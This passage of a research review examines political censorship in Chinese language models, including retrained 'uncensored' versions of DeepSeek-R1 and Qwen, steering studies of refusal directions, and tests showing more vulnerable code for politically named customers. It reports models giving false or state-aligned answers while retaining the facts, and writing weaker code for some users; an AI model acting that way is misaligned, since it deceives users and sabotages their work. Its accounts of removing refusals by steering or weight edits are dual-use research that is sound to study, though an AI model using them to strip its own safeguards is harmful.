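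Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern across languages in the commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent for questions that weren't about China. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their national language, GPT and Claude models also tended to be more favourable to a government in its own language when the country's press was less free.

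Developers in any country can take in state-controlled text by training on the open web. DeepSeek-R1 was the only commercial model in these tests that wasn't American, and the study found its answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 percent of the questions, in both Chinese and English. GPT-4o had also learned phrases from state media, so exposure to such text can't explain the difference on its own. DeepSeek must have used more of it, filtered out more of the alternatives or changed the model in post-training.

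Bladon and Bent's data also give some support to an effect of pretraining, despite the title of their paper. All seven base models scored China higher when asked in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. The assistants' shifts were not reliably larger than those of their base models, so the language effect may exist before post-training. However, Bladon and Bent had Claude translate the questions in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that style could have caused some of the shift.

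### Facts that remain in the weights

Chinese rules require developers to filter their pretraining data, and a strict filter could leave a model ignorant of the events it denies. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 is not generally ignorant of them. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. The models often stated falsehoods but sometimes answered correctly. Correct answers to a question about how people in China remember June 1989, for instance, include candles and the photograph of "Tank Man", details that a model would be unlikely to produce by chance if it had never seen them.

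The occasional correct answers show that filtering hasn't removed everything, but they don't prove that post-training suppressed the facts. A model trained on a hundred official accounts of Xinjiang for every critical one would also answer correctly now and then. Casademunt and colleagues provide better evidence for distinguishing the two explanations with their finding that the models could judge whether their own earlier answers were false nearly as well as an uncensored model could. If Qwen3 had simply learned the official account as fact, it should have rated its false answers as true.

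The researchers chose the questions because Qwen3 answered them badly, and preferred questions that drew a mix of true and false answers over ones that Qwen3 always refused. The results therefore don't show what share of the suppressed facts the models retain. If a model never gives a particular fact, it may have suppressed the fact completely or never learned it.

Post-training probably accounts for much of Qwen's special treatment of sensitive subjects. The origin of the milder framing is less certain, particularly in Chinese.

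### Experiments that could settle it

Bladon and Bent recommend comparing versions of a model saved after each stage of training, like those the developers of the American model OLMo publish. Answering this question would require such versions from a Chinese developer. If refusals first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the likely cause would be the example answers, and if they first appeared after training by reward, the likely cause would be the scorer.

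DeepSeek's published models provide part of such a series. They include the V3 base model and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from that base with rewards but without the usual example answers. The China Media Project's impression is that R1-Zero has few political restrictions, which suggests that the refusals came later. A proper test would put the same sensitive questions to R1-Zero, V3, R1 and R1-0528 on private machines, in both languages, and score the framing as well as the refusals.

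The base model needs a different measure. Researchers could take the opening of an article about June 1989 and compare the probabilities of two continuations of similar length, one giving the documented facts and the other the official account:

log p(facts | opening) − log p(official account | opening).

They could calculate this for a base model and every later version without asking the models any questions, which would avoid the main weakness of the multiple-choice test. The openings would need to come from several kinds of publication, since an opening in the style of Xinhua would favour the official continuation.

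Researchers could also post-train a Chinese base model themselves on ordinary instructions with no political content, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2. If the resulting assistant still recited the official position on Taiwan, the cause would have to be in pretraining. If it answered plainly in English but kept the official framing in Chinese, the refusals and set answers of the company's own assistant would come from its post-training, and much of the framing from the Chinese text in the pretraining data.

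## R1 1776 and other models retrained to answer

If post-training teaches a model to refuse questions about June 1989, further post-training should be able to teach it to answer them. Hobbyists had some success with this before DeepSeek became famous. In June 2024, Willison (2024) summarised Leonard Lin's tests of Alibaba's Qwen 2 and several retrained versions of it from the Dolphin family. The Dolphin versions seemed to have lost most or all of the original's political behaviour. Qwen 2 itself had refused over 80 percent less often in Chinese than in English, but some of its replies were lectures or nationalist propaganda, so reducing refusals would not have been enough.

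Perplexity used the same approach to retrain the full DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that was one of the best then available. It released the result as R1 1776 on 18 February 2025.

### How Perplexity made R1 1776

Perplexity started from about 300 topics that human experts had identified as censored in China. It then built a multilingual classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find user prompts about those topics. It used only prompts from users who had consented, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. The search produced about 40,000 prompts in several languages.

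Press accounts differ on what these prompts had in common. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, they had all previously triggered censored responses. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, in the newsletter The Batch, says only that the classifier had marked them as sensitive. If The Batch is right, R1 may already have answered some of them properly and would have learned little from those examples.

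Perplexity named getting accurate, well-reasoned answers to its prompts as one of its biggest challenges. R1 was a poor source because on sensitive subjects it often skips its reasoning and repeats an official statement. Training on answers without reasoning would also have been risky, since the model could learn to stop reasoning. The Decoder notes that Perplexity has not disclosed where it got the answers and reasoning. If another company's model wrote them, R1 1776 is partly a distillation of that model and may repeat its account of Taiwan or Xinjiang.

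eWeek reported that Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 on this material with NeMo 2.0, Nvidia's software for training large models. The retrained model answered the question about Taiwan's independence and Nvidia's share price, which R1 had avoided, with a financial analysis that considered Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

Perplexity's model card covers the model's purpose and evaluation, but not the figures of 300 topics and 40,000 prompts, which come from press reports of the company's announcement. The card doesn't include the training examples or the test questions, so outsiders can't check the facts that Perplexity taught the model or repeat its evaluation. A user named Jefeng asked for the training examples on the model's Hugging Face page, in a post titled *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?*

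For that evaluation, Perplexity compiled more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely a model was to evade each question or give an "overly sanitized" answer. This standard is broader than a count of refusals, so it partly addresses the objection that such counts miss reframing.

Perplexity's test may not have caught much of the reframing, so a model could have done well on it with a good deal of official framing left. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes how the original R1 withheld facts, avoided sensitive terms and dismissed critical facts as "bias". A judge can't notice a missing fact without already knowing it. The model card doesn't define a sanitized answer, and the AI judges in Yang and colleagues' study of image-reading models missed more than half of the slanted answers.

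Perplexity also compared R1 1776 with R1 on standard benchmarks and found that they performed equally well. The Batch lists four: MMLU (general knowledge), DROP (reading), and MATH-500 and AIME 2024 (mathematics). The retraining therefore probably did not seriously damage the model's reasoning. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so it could miss a small decline, and none of the four benchmarks is designed to detect changes in how a model writes about politics outside China.

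### Censorship in the compressed version

Outside testers soon found censorship in R1 1776. xlr8harder, the pseudonymous developer of SpeechMap, gave several models 50 requests to write criticism of governments, such as an essay on the Great Firewall. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that R1 1776 refused many of the Chinese requests, and that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less willing to comply in Chinese than in English. When Colville asked R1 1776 about Taiwan in Chinese, it also gave the Chinese government's position. Incomplete training in Chinese could explain both results, but a technical problem on Perplexity's servers may also have contributed.

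*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that problem while testing a new way to look for refusals. A fixed set of questions can reveal only refusals on subjects its writers thought of. Rager and colleagues instead had a model list subjects it might avoid, write six requests about each, and try to answer them. If it failed at least half the time, they recorded the subject as refused and used it to generate more subjects. They then grouped similar subjects into clusters.

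They applied this to a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 that Perplexity had built on Meta's Llama. They ran it with each weight stored in either 16 bits or 8. The 8-bit model refused ten clusters of subjects sensitive to the Communist Party, including human rights, censorship, and one covering Taiwan and Xinjiang, while the 16-bit model refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit model left its reasoning section empty and apologised, as R1 does.

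Perplexity's paid interface behaved similarly. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model but was serving customers a compressed one, which was substantially more censored. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. If xlr8harder and Colville used the hosted model before then, compression could explain some of what they found.

Storing weights in fewer bits is called *quantization*, and developers do it to save memory and computing time. A common 8-bit method divides a group of weights into equal steps of size s and rounds each weight w to the nearest step:

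ŵ = s · round(w / s), where s = max|w| / 127.

Suppose that the largest weight in a group is 0.508, which makes s equal to 0.004, and that retraining adds 0.0005 to each of the other weights. A weight that rises from 0.1010 to 0.1015 rounds to 0.100 both before and after, so its change disappears. A weight that rises from 0.1018 to 0.1023 passes the midpoint at 0.102, so it rounds to 0.100 before and 0.104 after, a change eight times as large as the one retraining made. If the weights are evenly spread, about one in eight passes a midpoint, and the rest round to the same value as before.

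Rounding preserves small changes on average. One weight in eight moves by 0.004, so the average change is still 0.0005. But every weight now has a rounding error of up to 0.002, four times the size of that change. Across millions of weights these errors largely cancel out, which is why 8-bit models usually perform almost as well as the originals.

Errors that small can still change a model's response when two responses are almost equally likely. If retraining has made an answer about Tiananmen only slightly more likely than the old apology, a small error can make the apology more likely again. Once a model has produced the first words of an apology, it usually completes it.

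Rager and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they compared the two forms of only one model. They also focused on refusals, so the 16-bit version's clean result doesn't rule out slanted answers. But the finding limits what Perplexity can mean by removing censorship. Rounding errors are very unlikely to have created R1's pattern of refusing with an empty reasoning section from nothing. The retrained weights must still have contained the old behaviour, so the retraining must have overridden it without deleting it.

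### Microsoft's version

Microsoft used much more training data for its own retrained R1, MAI-DS-R1, which it released in April 2025. The announcement by Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues describes about 350,000 examples on blocked topics. The team collected keywords, turned them into questions, translated the questions, and used R1 and Microsoft's internal models to write reasoning and answers. R1's role in writing its own retraining data fits the evidence that censored models still contain many of the suppressed facts, though Microsoft doesn't separate R1's contribution from that of its internal models. Using R1 could also have carried some of its framing into the new data.

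The examples are hard to assess because Microsoft describes them, in its summary of the data, only as internally developed material on topics "with reported biases".

Hassan and colleagues tested R1, R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 on about 3,300 prompts that R1 had blocked, written in 11 languages. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 percent of them and R1 1776 answered 99.1 percent, a difference of about seven prompts, which is too small to show that either model is more willing to answer. MAI-DS-R1's rate was 2.2 times R1's, so R1 must have answered about 45 percent of the prompts it had earlier blocked. This suggests that R1's refusals vary from one attempt to the next. A test that uses only prompts the original model refused once will therefore exaggerate the effect of retraining, because the original model would also answer some of them on a second try.

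The three models differed more in the quality of their answers. An AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 4, mainly for its relevance to the question. MAI-DS-R1's average was 2.1 times R1's and 1.3 times R1 1776's. With a maximum score of 4, R1 1776 can't have averaged much more than 3, even though it answered almost everything. Hassan and colleagues think it lost points for "templated responses", which were factual but not always relevant, and give the example of a question about the pros and cons of population control.

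If this is right, Perplexity may have replaced one kind of stock answer with another. A model trained on thousands of similar replies about censored topics could learn their structure and use it whenever one of those topics comes up. But Microsoft was evaluating a competitor's product with its own judge and prompts. The judge also didn't score political slant, so its scores don't show which model gives the more balanced account of Xinjiang.

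Unlike Perplexity, Microsoft trained its model, MAI-DS-R1, to refuse requests on new grounds. Its stated goal was to reduce "CCP-aligned restrictions" while improving protection against harm. Microsoft added 110,000 safety examples from the published training data of Tulu 3, an American open model. On 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, MAI-DS-R1 produced harmful content less than half as often as either R1 or R1 1776.

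In Microsoft's sample answers, R1 1776 wrote a detailed script for a romance scam and reproduced most of the lyrics of a Billy Joel song. MAI-DS-R1 declined both requests, citing fraud for the script and copyright for the lyrics. Microsoft had removed restrictions that suit the Chinese government and added some that an American company would want. MAI-DS-R1 is thus a small, well-documented case of a developer deliberately fine-tuning a Chinese model to follow American standards of refusal. It doesn't show that DeepSeek did the same when it built R1.

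Few people seem to have used the model for long. No provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, has served it since 12 December 2025, according to the site's *MAI DS R1* listing. The weights are still public, but a model this large needs expensive hardware, which makes independent tests less likely.

### Retrained and edited Qwen models

By 2026, American companies were retraining smaller and newer models. Nous Research, a laboratory in Texas, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to make Arete-27B. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22 percent to 1 percent on Nous's own evaluation, about the same rate as for the Western models Nous tested. Nous says the model also kept its ability to carry out tasks.

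The training set contained about 52.8 million tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Nous concluded that Alibaba had added Qwen's political bias late, as a shallow layer that a small amount of training could remove "without disturbing anything underneath".

The small amount of fine-tuning needed is good evidence that Qwen's political answers are easy to change, but much weaker evidence about whether they came from pretraining or post-training. Modest fine-tuning can override habits from either stage, just as it can turn a base model into an assistant. Nous's result would look the same whether the training had removed a shallow habit or masked a deeper one, and Perplexity's problem with quantization is a reason to take masking seriously. Running Arete-27B in 8-bit and 4-bit forms would be an easy way to check.

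Nous also measured accuracy, which improved less. It rose from 2.32 to 2.98 on a five-point scale, according to *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда* on the Russian technology site iXBT. The retrained model almost never gave propaganda, but its average answer was still only moderately accurate. Qwen may never have learned some of the facts, in which case training it to answer openly is not enough. Its size may also be a reason, since a model with 27 billion parameters makes mistakes on many subjects, political or not. Comparing its accuracy with that of Western models of the same size would help to separate these explanations.

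Nous openly aimed to "reinforce Western values" as well as remove censorship. Its 803 test prompts covered free speech, ideology, free markets, education, data protection, democracy and the environment. For the retraining it used Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, presumably to write the example answers. It had first considered Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but decided that this model, though also American, had absorbed too many Chinese values.

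The project is somewhat at odds with Haslett and colleagues' finding that Chinese models already answer moral questions much as Americans do. If that finding holds for Qwen3.8, most of the improvement should have come from prompts on which the Chinese government has a position, and answers to ordinary questions about schooling or privacy should have changed little. The overall figures could hide this pattern, but results for each of the seven categories would show whether Nous changed Qwen's general values or only its politics.

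Other companies edit a model's weights directly. In December 2025 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released an edited version of the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next, made without new training data. In *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025), it claims that the model behaves exactly as before on prompts that Qwen doesn't censor. In July 2026 it announced edited versions of two more Chinese models in *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026), and claimed to have found and removed the specific weights responsible for the restrictions. That claim is stronger than Perplexity's, and it depends on political refusals having their own mechanism. Researchers have used steering experiments to investigate whether they do.

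Hirundo, an AI security company, also altered a Qwen model. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the original model did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Hirundo also found that altering Alibaba's programming model removed a difference in the security of the code it wrote for American and Chinese customers, according to iXBT's *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026).

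The headline results for all these models come from the companies that made them, each using its own questions. A company that writes both the training examples and the test may include the same subjects in each, in which case its score measures how well the model learned those subjects. Multiverse published its questions and evaluation software with the 2025 release, so outsiders can check its results and run the same test on competitors' models. R1 1776 has had the most outside scrutiny, and outside tests found problems that Perplexity's evaluation missed.

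### Willingness, accuracy and neutrality

A company that claims to have removed censorship may mean that its model now answers the question, that the answer is correct, or that the answer is fair to all sides of a dispute. The evidence is strongest for the first claim. For R1 1776, it comes from Microsoft's test and from Rager and colleagues' results for the uncompressed 70-billion-parameter version. Microsoft's figure of 99.1 percent carries some weight because Microsoft competes with Perplexity and has no reason to flatter it.

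There is less evidence that the answers are accurate. Nous reported a modest gain, and Microsoft's satisfaction score measured mainly relevance, but a relevant answer can still be wrong. A model that always gave a death toll for Tiananmen would satisfy a judge looking for evasion, even if it invented the number. A better test would use questions with documented answers and give credit for saying that a figure is unknown or disputed, as the number of deaths in June 1989 is.

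Neutrality is the hardest property to establish. Perplexity describes R1 1776 as "unbiased", but TBPN Digest's *Perplexity open-sources r1-1776, an uncensored DeepSeek r1 variant* (2025) treats the name as a deliberate American reference. One could object that the name and choice of topics make R1 1776 a political project that replaces Chinese positions with American ones.

The topic list is easier to defend than the name, because Chinese censors had already determined which subjects needed attention. Many of those subjects also involve plain facts that retraining could restore, such as that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. The objection is stronger for questions such as whether Taiwan is a country, where a model can repeat Beijing's position, adopt Taipei's or describe the dispute. Perplexity had to choose among these when it selected its training answers, but readers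 can't see which it chose because it hasn't published them.

The companies also test for bias in only one direction. They count refusals, sanitized answers and propaganda that favour Beijing, so a retrained Qwen 2.5 could pass every test they have described while favouring the United States as strongly as the original favoured China. Bladon and Bent's multiple-choice test would be a useful addition because it can detect a preference for either country.

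## Whether political refusals can be separated inside the model

Multiverse Computing claims to have removed the specific weights behind a model's political restrictions, which assumes that those restrictions have their own mechanism. But a Chinese model might use the same mechanism to refuse a question about June 1989 and a request for help with fraud. In that case, removing its political refusals would also make it more willing to help with fraud. Researchers test this by changing a model's internal activity while it runs and checking which refusals disappear.

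### Refusal as a direction

If we treat a model's activations as coordinates, each prompt becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The prompts a model refuses tend to lie in a different region from the ones it answers, so researchers can represent refusal as an arrow from the average answered prompt to the average refused one. Adding some of that arrow to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. An arrow used this way is called a *steering vector*. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect ends when researchers stop applying it.

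In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controlled chat models' refusals of harmful requests. If political refusals used the same direction, removing one kind of refusal would also remove the other. If political refusals had their own direction at right angles to the first, moving along one wouldn't change a prompt's position on the other, just as walking north doesn't take you any further east. Cosine similarity, which Haslett and colleagues used to compare survey answers, also measures how much two directions overlap, and it is 0 when they are at right angles.

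Two kinds of refusal can depend on each other even if their directions inside the model are at right angles, because later steps can combine the two signals into one decision to refuse. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) credits this point to Wollschläger and colleagues, who found several refusal directions where Arditi and colleagues had found one. To test for independence, researchers therefore have to remove one direction and check whether the other kind of refusal changes.

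*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activations for each of 11 types of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities, but none of the types is political. In Google's Gemma 2, the directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them made the model refuse more of everything, which suggests a single control. But when the safety direction was removed, about 30 to 50 percent of the refusals remained in some categories unrelated to safety. The removal result is better evidence about separation, because a strong enough push towards refusal could make the model refuse everything even if it normally had several reasons to refuse.

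### Skipped reasoning in DeepSeek's smaller models

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, first calculated a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests in eight small chat models, four Chinese (three Qwen models and one from 01.AI) and four American (two from Google's Gemma family and two from Meta's Llama family). Subtracting the direction reduced Qwen 2.5 7B's average probability of refusing harmful requests from 0.91 to 0.06 on one benchmark. Adding it made six of the eight models refuse nearly all of a set of harmless instructions. These results show that ordinary safety refusals can be controlled in similar ways in the Chinese and American models, but they reveal little about censorship because the researchers didn't use political prompts to find the direction.

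They then studied three Qwen-based models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Like R1, these models sometimes skip their reasoning, and they skipped it far more often on subjects sensitive in China than on harmful requests.

| Model size | Harmful: refused | Harmful: reasoning skipped | Sensitive: refused | Sensitive: reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.6% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
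| 7B | 23.0% | 5.1% | 32.4% | 75.3% |
| 32B | 25.7% | 2.9% | 43.6% | 74.8% |

The models usually reasoned about a harmful request before declining it, sometimes mentioning guidelines, but nearly all their refusals on political subjects came without any reasoning. In the 7B model, about another 44 percent of replies to sensitive prompts skipped the reasoning but contained no refusal phrase, and these often followed the government's line. The visible difference between the two kinds of refusal makes a separate mechanism more plausible.

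Cyberey and Evans found a direction for this "thought suppression" in the 7B model by comparing prompts according to how likely the model was to end its reasoning immediately. Subtracting the direction made the model more likely to reason normally. It could then explain why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, which suggests that it still had some of the facts it had withheld. But the direction wasn't exclusively political. Sensitive prompts scored highest on it, and harmful prompts also scored higher than harmless ones.

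The evidence that steering improves political answers consists of examples, so it doesn't show how often the method works. In one example, a model asked about Taiwan first upheld the One-China principle. With some steering it described the issue as complex, and with more it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. There is no obvious reason to treat any one of these as the model's real answer, which is a problem for anyone using steering to find out what a model would say without censorship.

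### Political and harmful requests in Qwen

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) tested whether political refusals can be removed without weakening safety refusals. The researchers work at Multiverse Computing, which has a commercial interest in the result. They calculated steering directions from prompts that Qwen models refused and prompts they answered, then tested the steered models on 340 questions about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests. An AI judge also counted deflections, omissions and state-aligned answers as refusals, so the political figures include some responses that a search for apologies would miss.

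| Model | Political refusals, before → after | Harmful requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, 80B | 92.4% → 23.8% | 99% → 99% |
| Reasoning model, 4B | 81.5% → 34.7% | 98% → 78% |
| Model without reasoning, 4B | 89.1% → 32.7% | 99% → 55% |

The result for the 80B model is the best evidence that political refusals can be separated from safety refusals. If both had depended entirely on the same direction, a change large enough to remove three quarters of the political refusals should also have visibly changed the responses to harmful requests. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the 80B model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while the 4B models compress them into similar representations.

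The table shows only the most successful of the eight ways the researchers calculated the 80B model's direction. With the other seven, the share of harmful requests refused fell to between 81 and 92 percent. They then used the most successful method on the 4B models, so the larger model may seem to have done better partly because the method was chosen to suit it. The harmful requests were also clear cases. García-Ferrero and colleagues had considered a refusal rate of 30 to 40 percent on the political set a reasonable target, because some of its prompts could incite insurrection or other serious crimes. The steered model refused 23.8 percent, which suggests that it answered some of those prompts too.

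The effect on general ability was mostly small. The 80B model's score fell from 96.7 to 96.1 percent on school mathematics and from 95.7 to 93.9 percent on coding, but it fell from 76.9 to 67.7 percent on difficult engineering questions. The researchers didn't measure whether the political answers were accurate, and they note that steering can't supply facts the model never learned.

Adding the direction raised the 80B model's refusals of questions about world politics, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing, from 25 percent to as much as 72 percent, and modestly raised its refusals of ordinary prompts. Trying to reach 100 percent made it refuse most ordinary prompts as well. The direction therefore seems to affect political questions in general, not only subjects that Beijing censors, and it still overlaps with refusal of other requests.

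García-Ferrero and colleagues note that the steering vector is spread across many dimensions, with the ten largest accounting for only 1.9 percent of its total magnitude. They treat this as evidence against a single refusal direction, but a single direction can involve every dimension, just as travelling northeast involves both north and east. The finding does suggest that deleting a few dimensions would not remove these refusals.

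### Right angles and wrong events

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, measured the angle between political and safety directions in five models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The directions were close to right angles in Qwen3, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 and a small DeepSeek model. In Zhipu's GLM-4, their cosine similarity was 0.93 (0 is a right angle), but it fell to 0.16 when Frank calculated the political direction from a broader set of prompts. For Yi, an earlier estimate from eight pairs of safety prompts was 0.83, but the estimate from 120 pairs was 0.06. Claims about overlap can therefore depend heavily on the choice and number of prompts.

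Removing the political direction from Qwen3 8B stopped the refusals but rarely produced accurate answers. Of 96 replies, 39 percent described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, another 20 percent gave the wrong date, and only 1 percent were accurate. Frank concludes that Qwen3 stores its knowledge of these events together with the signal to censor them.

A simpler explanation is that the direction mainly represented the prompt's subject. Frank calculated it by comparing prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects with prompts about other subjects, whether or not the model refused them. Removing the difference between Tiananmen and an American event could easily make the model confuse the two. Such a direction need not control censorship. Yi's activations distinguish sensitive subjects from ordinary ones, yet Yi refused none of the political questions in English. Some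 of the errors may also come from steering too strongly, since the replies were generated at several steering strengths and 19 percent were incoherent.

Frank also reports that removing the *safety* direction from Qwen3 8B removed its political censorship, even though the two directions were nearly at right angles. This would mean that both directions can control the same behavior. The replies give this only limited support, since 35 percent were still refusals, 23 percent were still evasive and none was fully accurate. These figures combine several intervention strengths, so a stronger setting may have worked better than the average.

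Frank reports that removing the political direction from the DeepSeek, GLM and Phi models increased accurate answers only slightly, from 15 out of 32 to 17, and reduced evasive answers from six to four. These models had already answered many of the questions properly, so there was little censorship to remove.

Political refusals may not have a single direction of their own either. A direction that Frank calculated from Tiananmen prompts eliminated Qwen3's refusals on that subject, but one calculated from eight subjects reduced refusals on a wider set of prompts only from 23.6 to about 18.4 percent. In a later study, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank found that Qwen3 8B refused only nine of 120 prompts, and that Tiananmen was the only one of 15 political subjects it refused consistently. Experiments on political refusal in this model may therefore mostly show how it handles Tiananmen.

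### Features that one model has and another lacks

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which behaviour to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead compared whole models. They used a *crosscoder*, a program that learns a common set of recurring patterns, called features, from the activity of two models reading the same text. Anthropic's summary of the study, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), likens an ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that tends to force a translation for every word, including words that exist in only one language. Jiralerspong and Bricken's version has a set of shared features and a separate set for each model.

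The researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3 8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using web pages and chatbot conversations. They used software to describe what each feature seemed to represent, then picked out potentially concerning ones to test by steering. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen's section, as well as narrower ones for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and the accusation that China traps poor countries in debt.

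Without steering, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the broad feature produced a more truthful answer, and amplifying it produced propaganda. Across 30 prompts, amplification increased agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and suppression reduced it, while the answers remained coherent. Steering Llama with the same feature had almost no effect. The feature seems to influence official framing as well as refusals, and a direction calculated only from refusals might miss the framing. It also seems specific to China, because amplifying it on prompts about other countries still produced content favouring the Party.

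Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. Researchers could amplify a national feature in both models, but only Qwen's appeared to shape its normal answers. Llama's may reflect an ability to write patriotic text, which any model trained on American web pages would have.

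The broad Chinese feature appeared in all five training runs of the crosscoder, and the American feature appeared in four. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar Chinese feature when they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a small DeepSeek model. This finding is not fully independent, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's method didn't single out politics on its own. They expected to find ideological features because of Rager and colleagues' work, and most of the features exclusive to one model had no meaningful effect on behaviour. They also found a feature they hadn't expected, which controls GPT-OSS-20B's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. This finding offers some support for the idea that a model can have separate features for refusing on different grounds. But they didn't report testing whether suppressing the Chinese feature makes Qwen more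 willing to help with harmful requests, so the study doesn't settle whether the controls for political and harm-related refusals overlap.

The 30-prompt results also depend on Claude as the judge. In Frank's study, another AI judge, Google's Gemini, labelled 43 replies as evasive in the Party's favour, but a human agreed on only 14. Errors that large could make a model look more censored than it is, but they wouldn't easily explain why Claude's ratings moved in opposite directions when the researchers amplified and suppressed the feature.

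Steering can show that a feature controls an answer, but not where the model learned the feature. Scripted news articles in pretraining or example answers in post-training could leave a direction that researchers can amplify or suppress. Anthropic says the comparison does not determine a feature's origin.

### What a decisive experiment would need

The most informative experiment would remove the political and safety directions separately from the same model, measuring refusals of both political and harmful requests each time. If each removal affected only its own kind of refusal, the mechanisms would be separate for practical purposes. If each removal reduced both kinds, they would share a mechanism. If removing the safety direction reduced both kinds, but removing the political direction reduced only political refusals, a separate political trigger would probably be leading to a common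 refusal step.

Researchers would have to calculate the political direction from refused and answered versions of the same questions, so that it didn't simply represent the topic. This is possible because Qwen3 sometimes answers a question truthfully and sometimes doesn't. They should then test the direction on topics they hadn't used to calculate it. They would also need to test borderline requests, such as help organising an illegal but peaceful protest, since a model could keep refusing obvious crimes while becoming less cautious about less clear cases.

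Raters should judge refusals, framing and accuracy separately, in English and Chinese, without knowing which replies came from a steered model. The Chinese test matters because *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that models deflected 23 percent of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English. The full DeepSeek-R1 would be a better subject than another 8B model, because it censors many topics besides Tiananmen, and because García-Ferrero and colleagues' results suggest that model size may matter.

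To find out where the mechanism came from, researchers would have to look for the same direction in the base model and in versions saved during post-training. Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that crosscoders can work poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, so researchers would probably need a different tool.

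## Whether political cues change the code a model writes

Steering experiments start from political questions, so they don't show how much a model's political training affects its other work. Code is a good test because the customer's name should not affect how safely a program stores passwords. If censorship is a self-contained addition, as Perplexity assumed, naming a sensitive group should at most trigger a refusal. If naming the group makes the code worse because of political training, that training has changed more than the model's political answers.

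Three companies have tested whether political cues affect the code a model writes. They changed a phrase in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request, and looked for security flaws in the code. The American security company CrowdStrike published the first results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton followed in June with *What's in America's Code?* (2026). In October Hirundo, which had already altered a Qwen chat model, published Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (2026). These are the companies' best-known comparisons.

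| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Luria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| Task | 50 coding tasks | An administrator's console | A web service that stores users' secrets |
| Customer named | An industrial control system based in Tibet | A US government agency | A US defence contractor |
| Baseline | No customer named | No customer named | A Chinese defence contractor |
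| Runs | 250 per phrase | Up to 15 per condition | 190 per phrase |
| Result | 27.2% of code vulnerable, against 19% | Vulnerability score 130% higher | 70% of apps hackable, against 59% |

Luria describes the last result only as a 19 percent increase. The two rates come from iXBT's *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая*.

### How strong the three results are

CrowdStrike ran R1's published weights, which rules out DeepSeek's hosted filter as the cause. It combined the 50 tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with no added phrase, and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. An AI judge rated the security of each reply from 1 to 5. On 85 replies that a person also rated, the judge correctly identified whether the code was vulnerable 91 percent of the time. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge could see whom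 the code was for. If it could, it might have rated the same flaw as more serious when it exposed a persecuted group.

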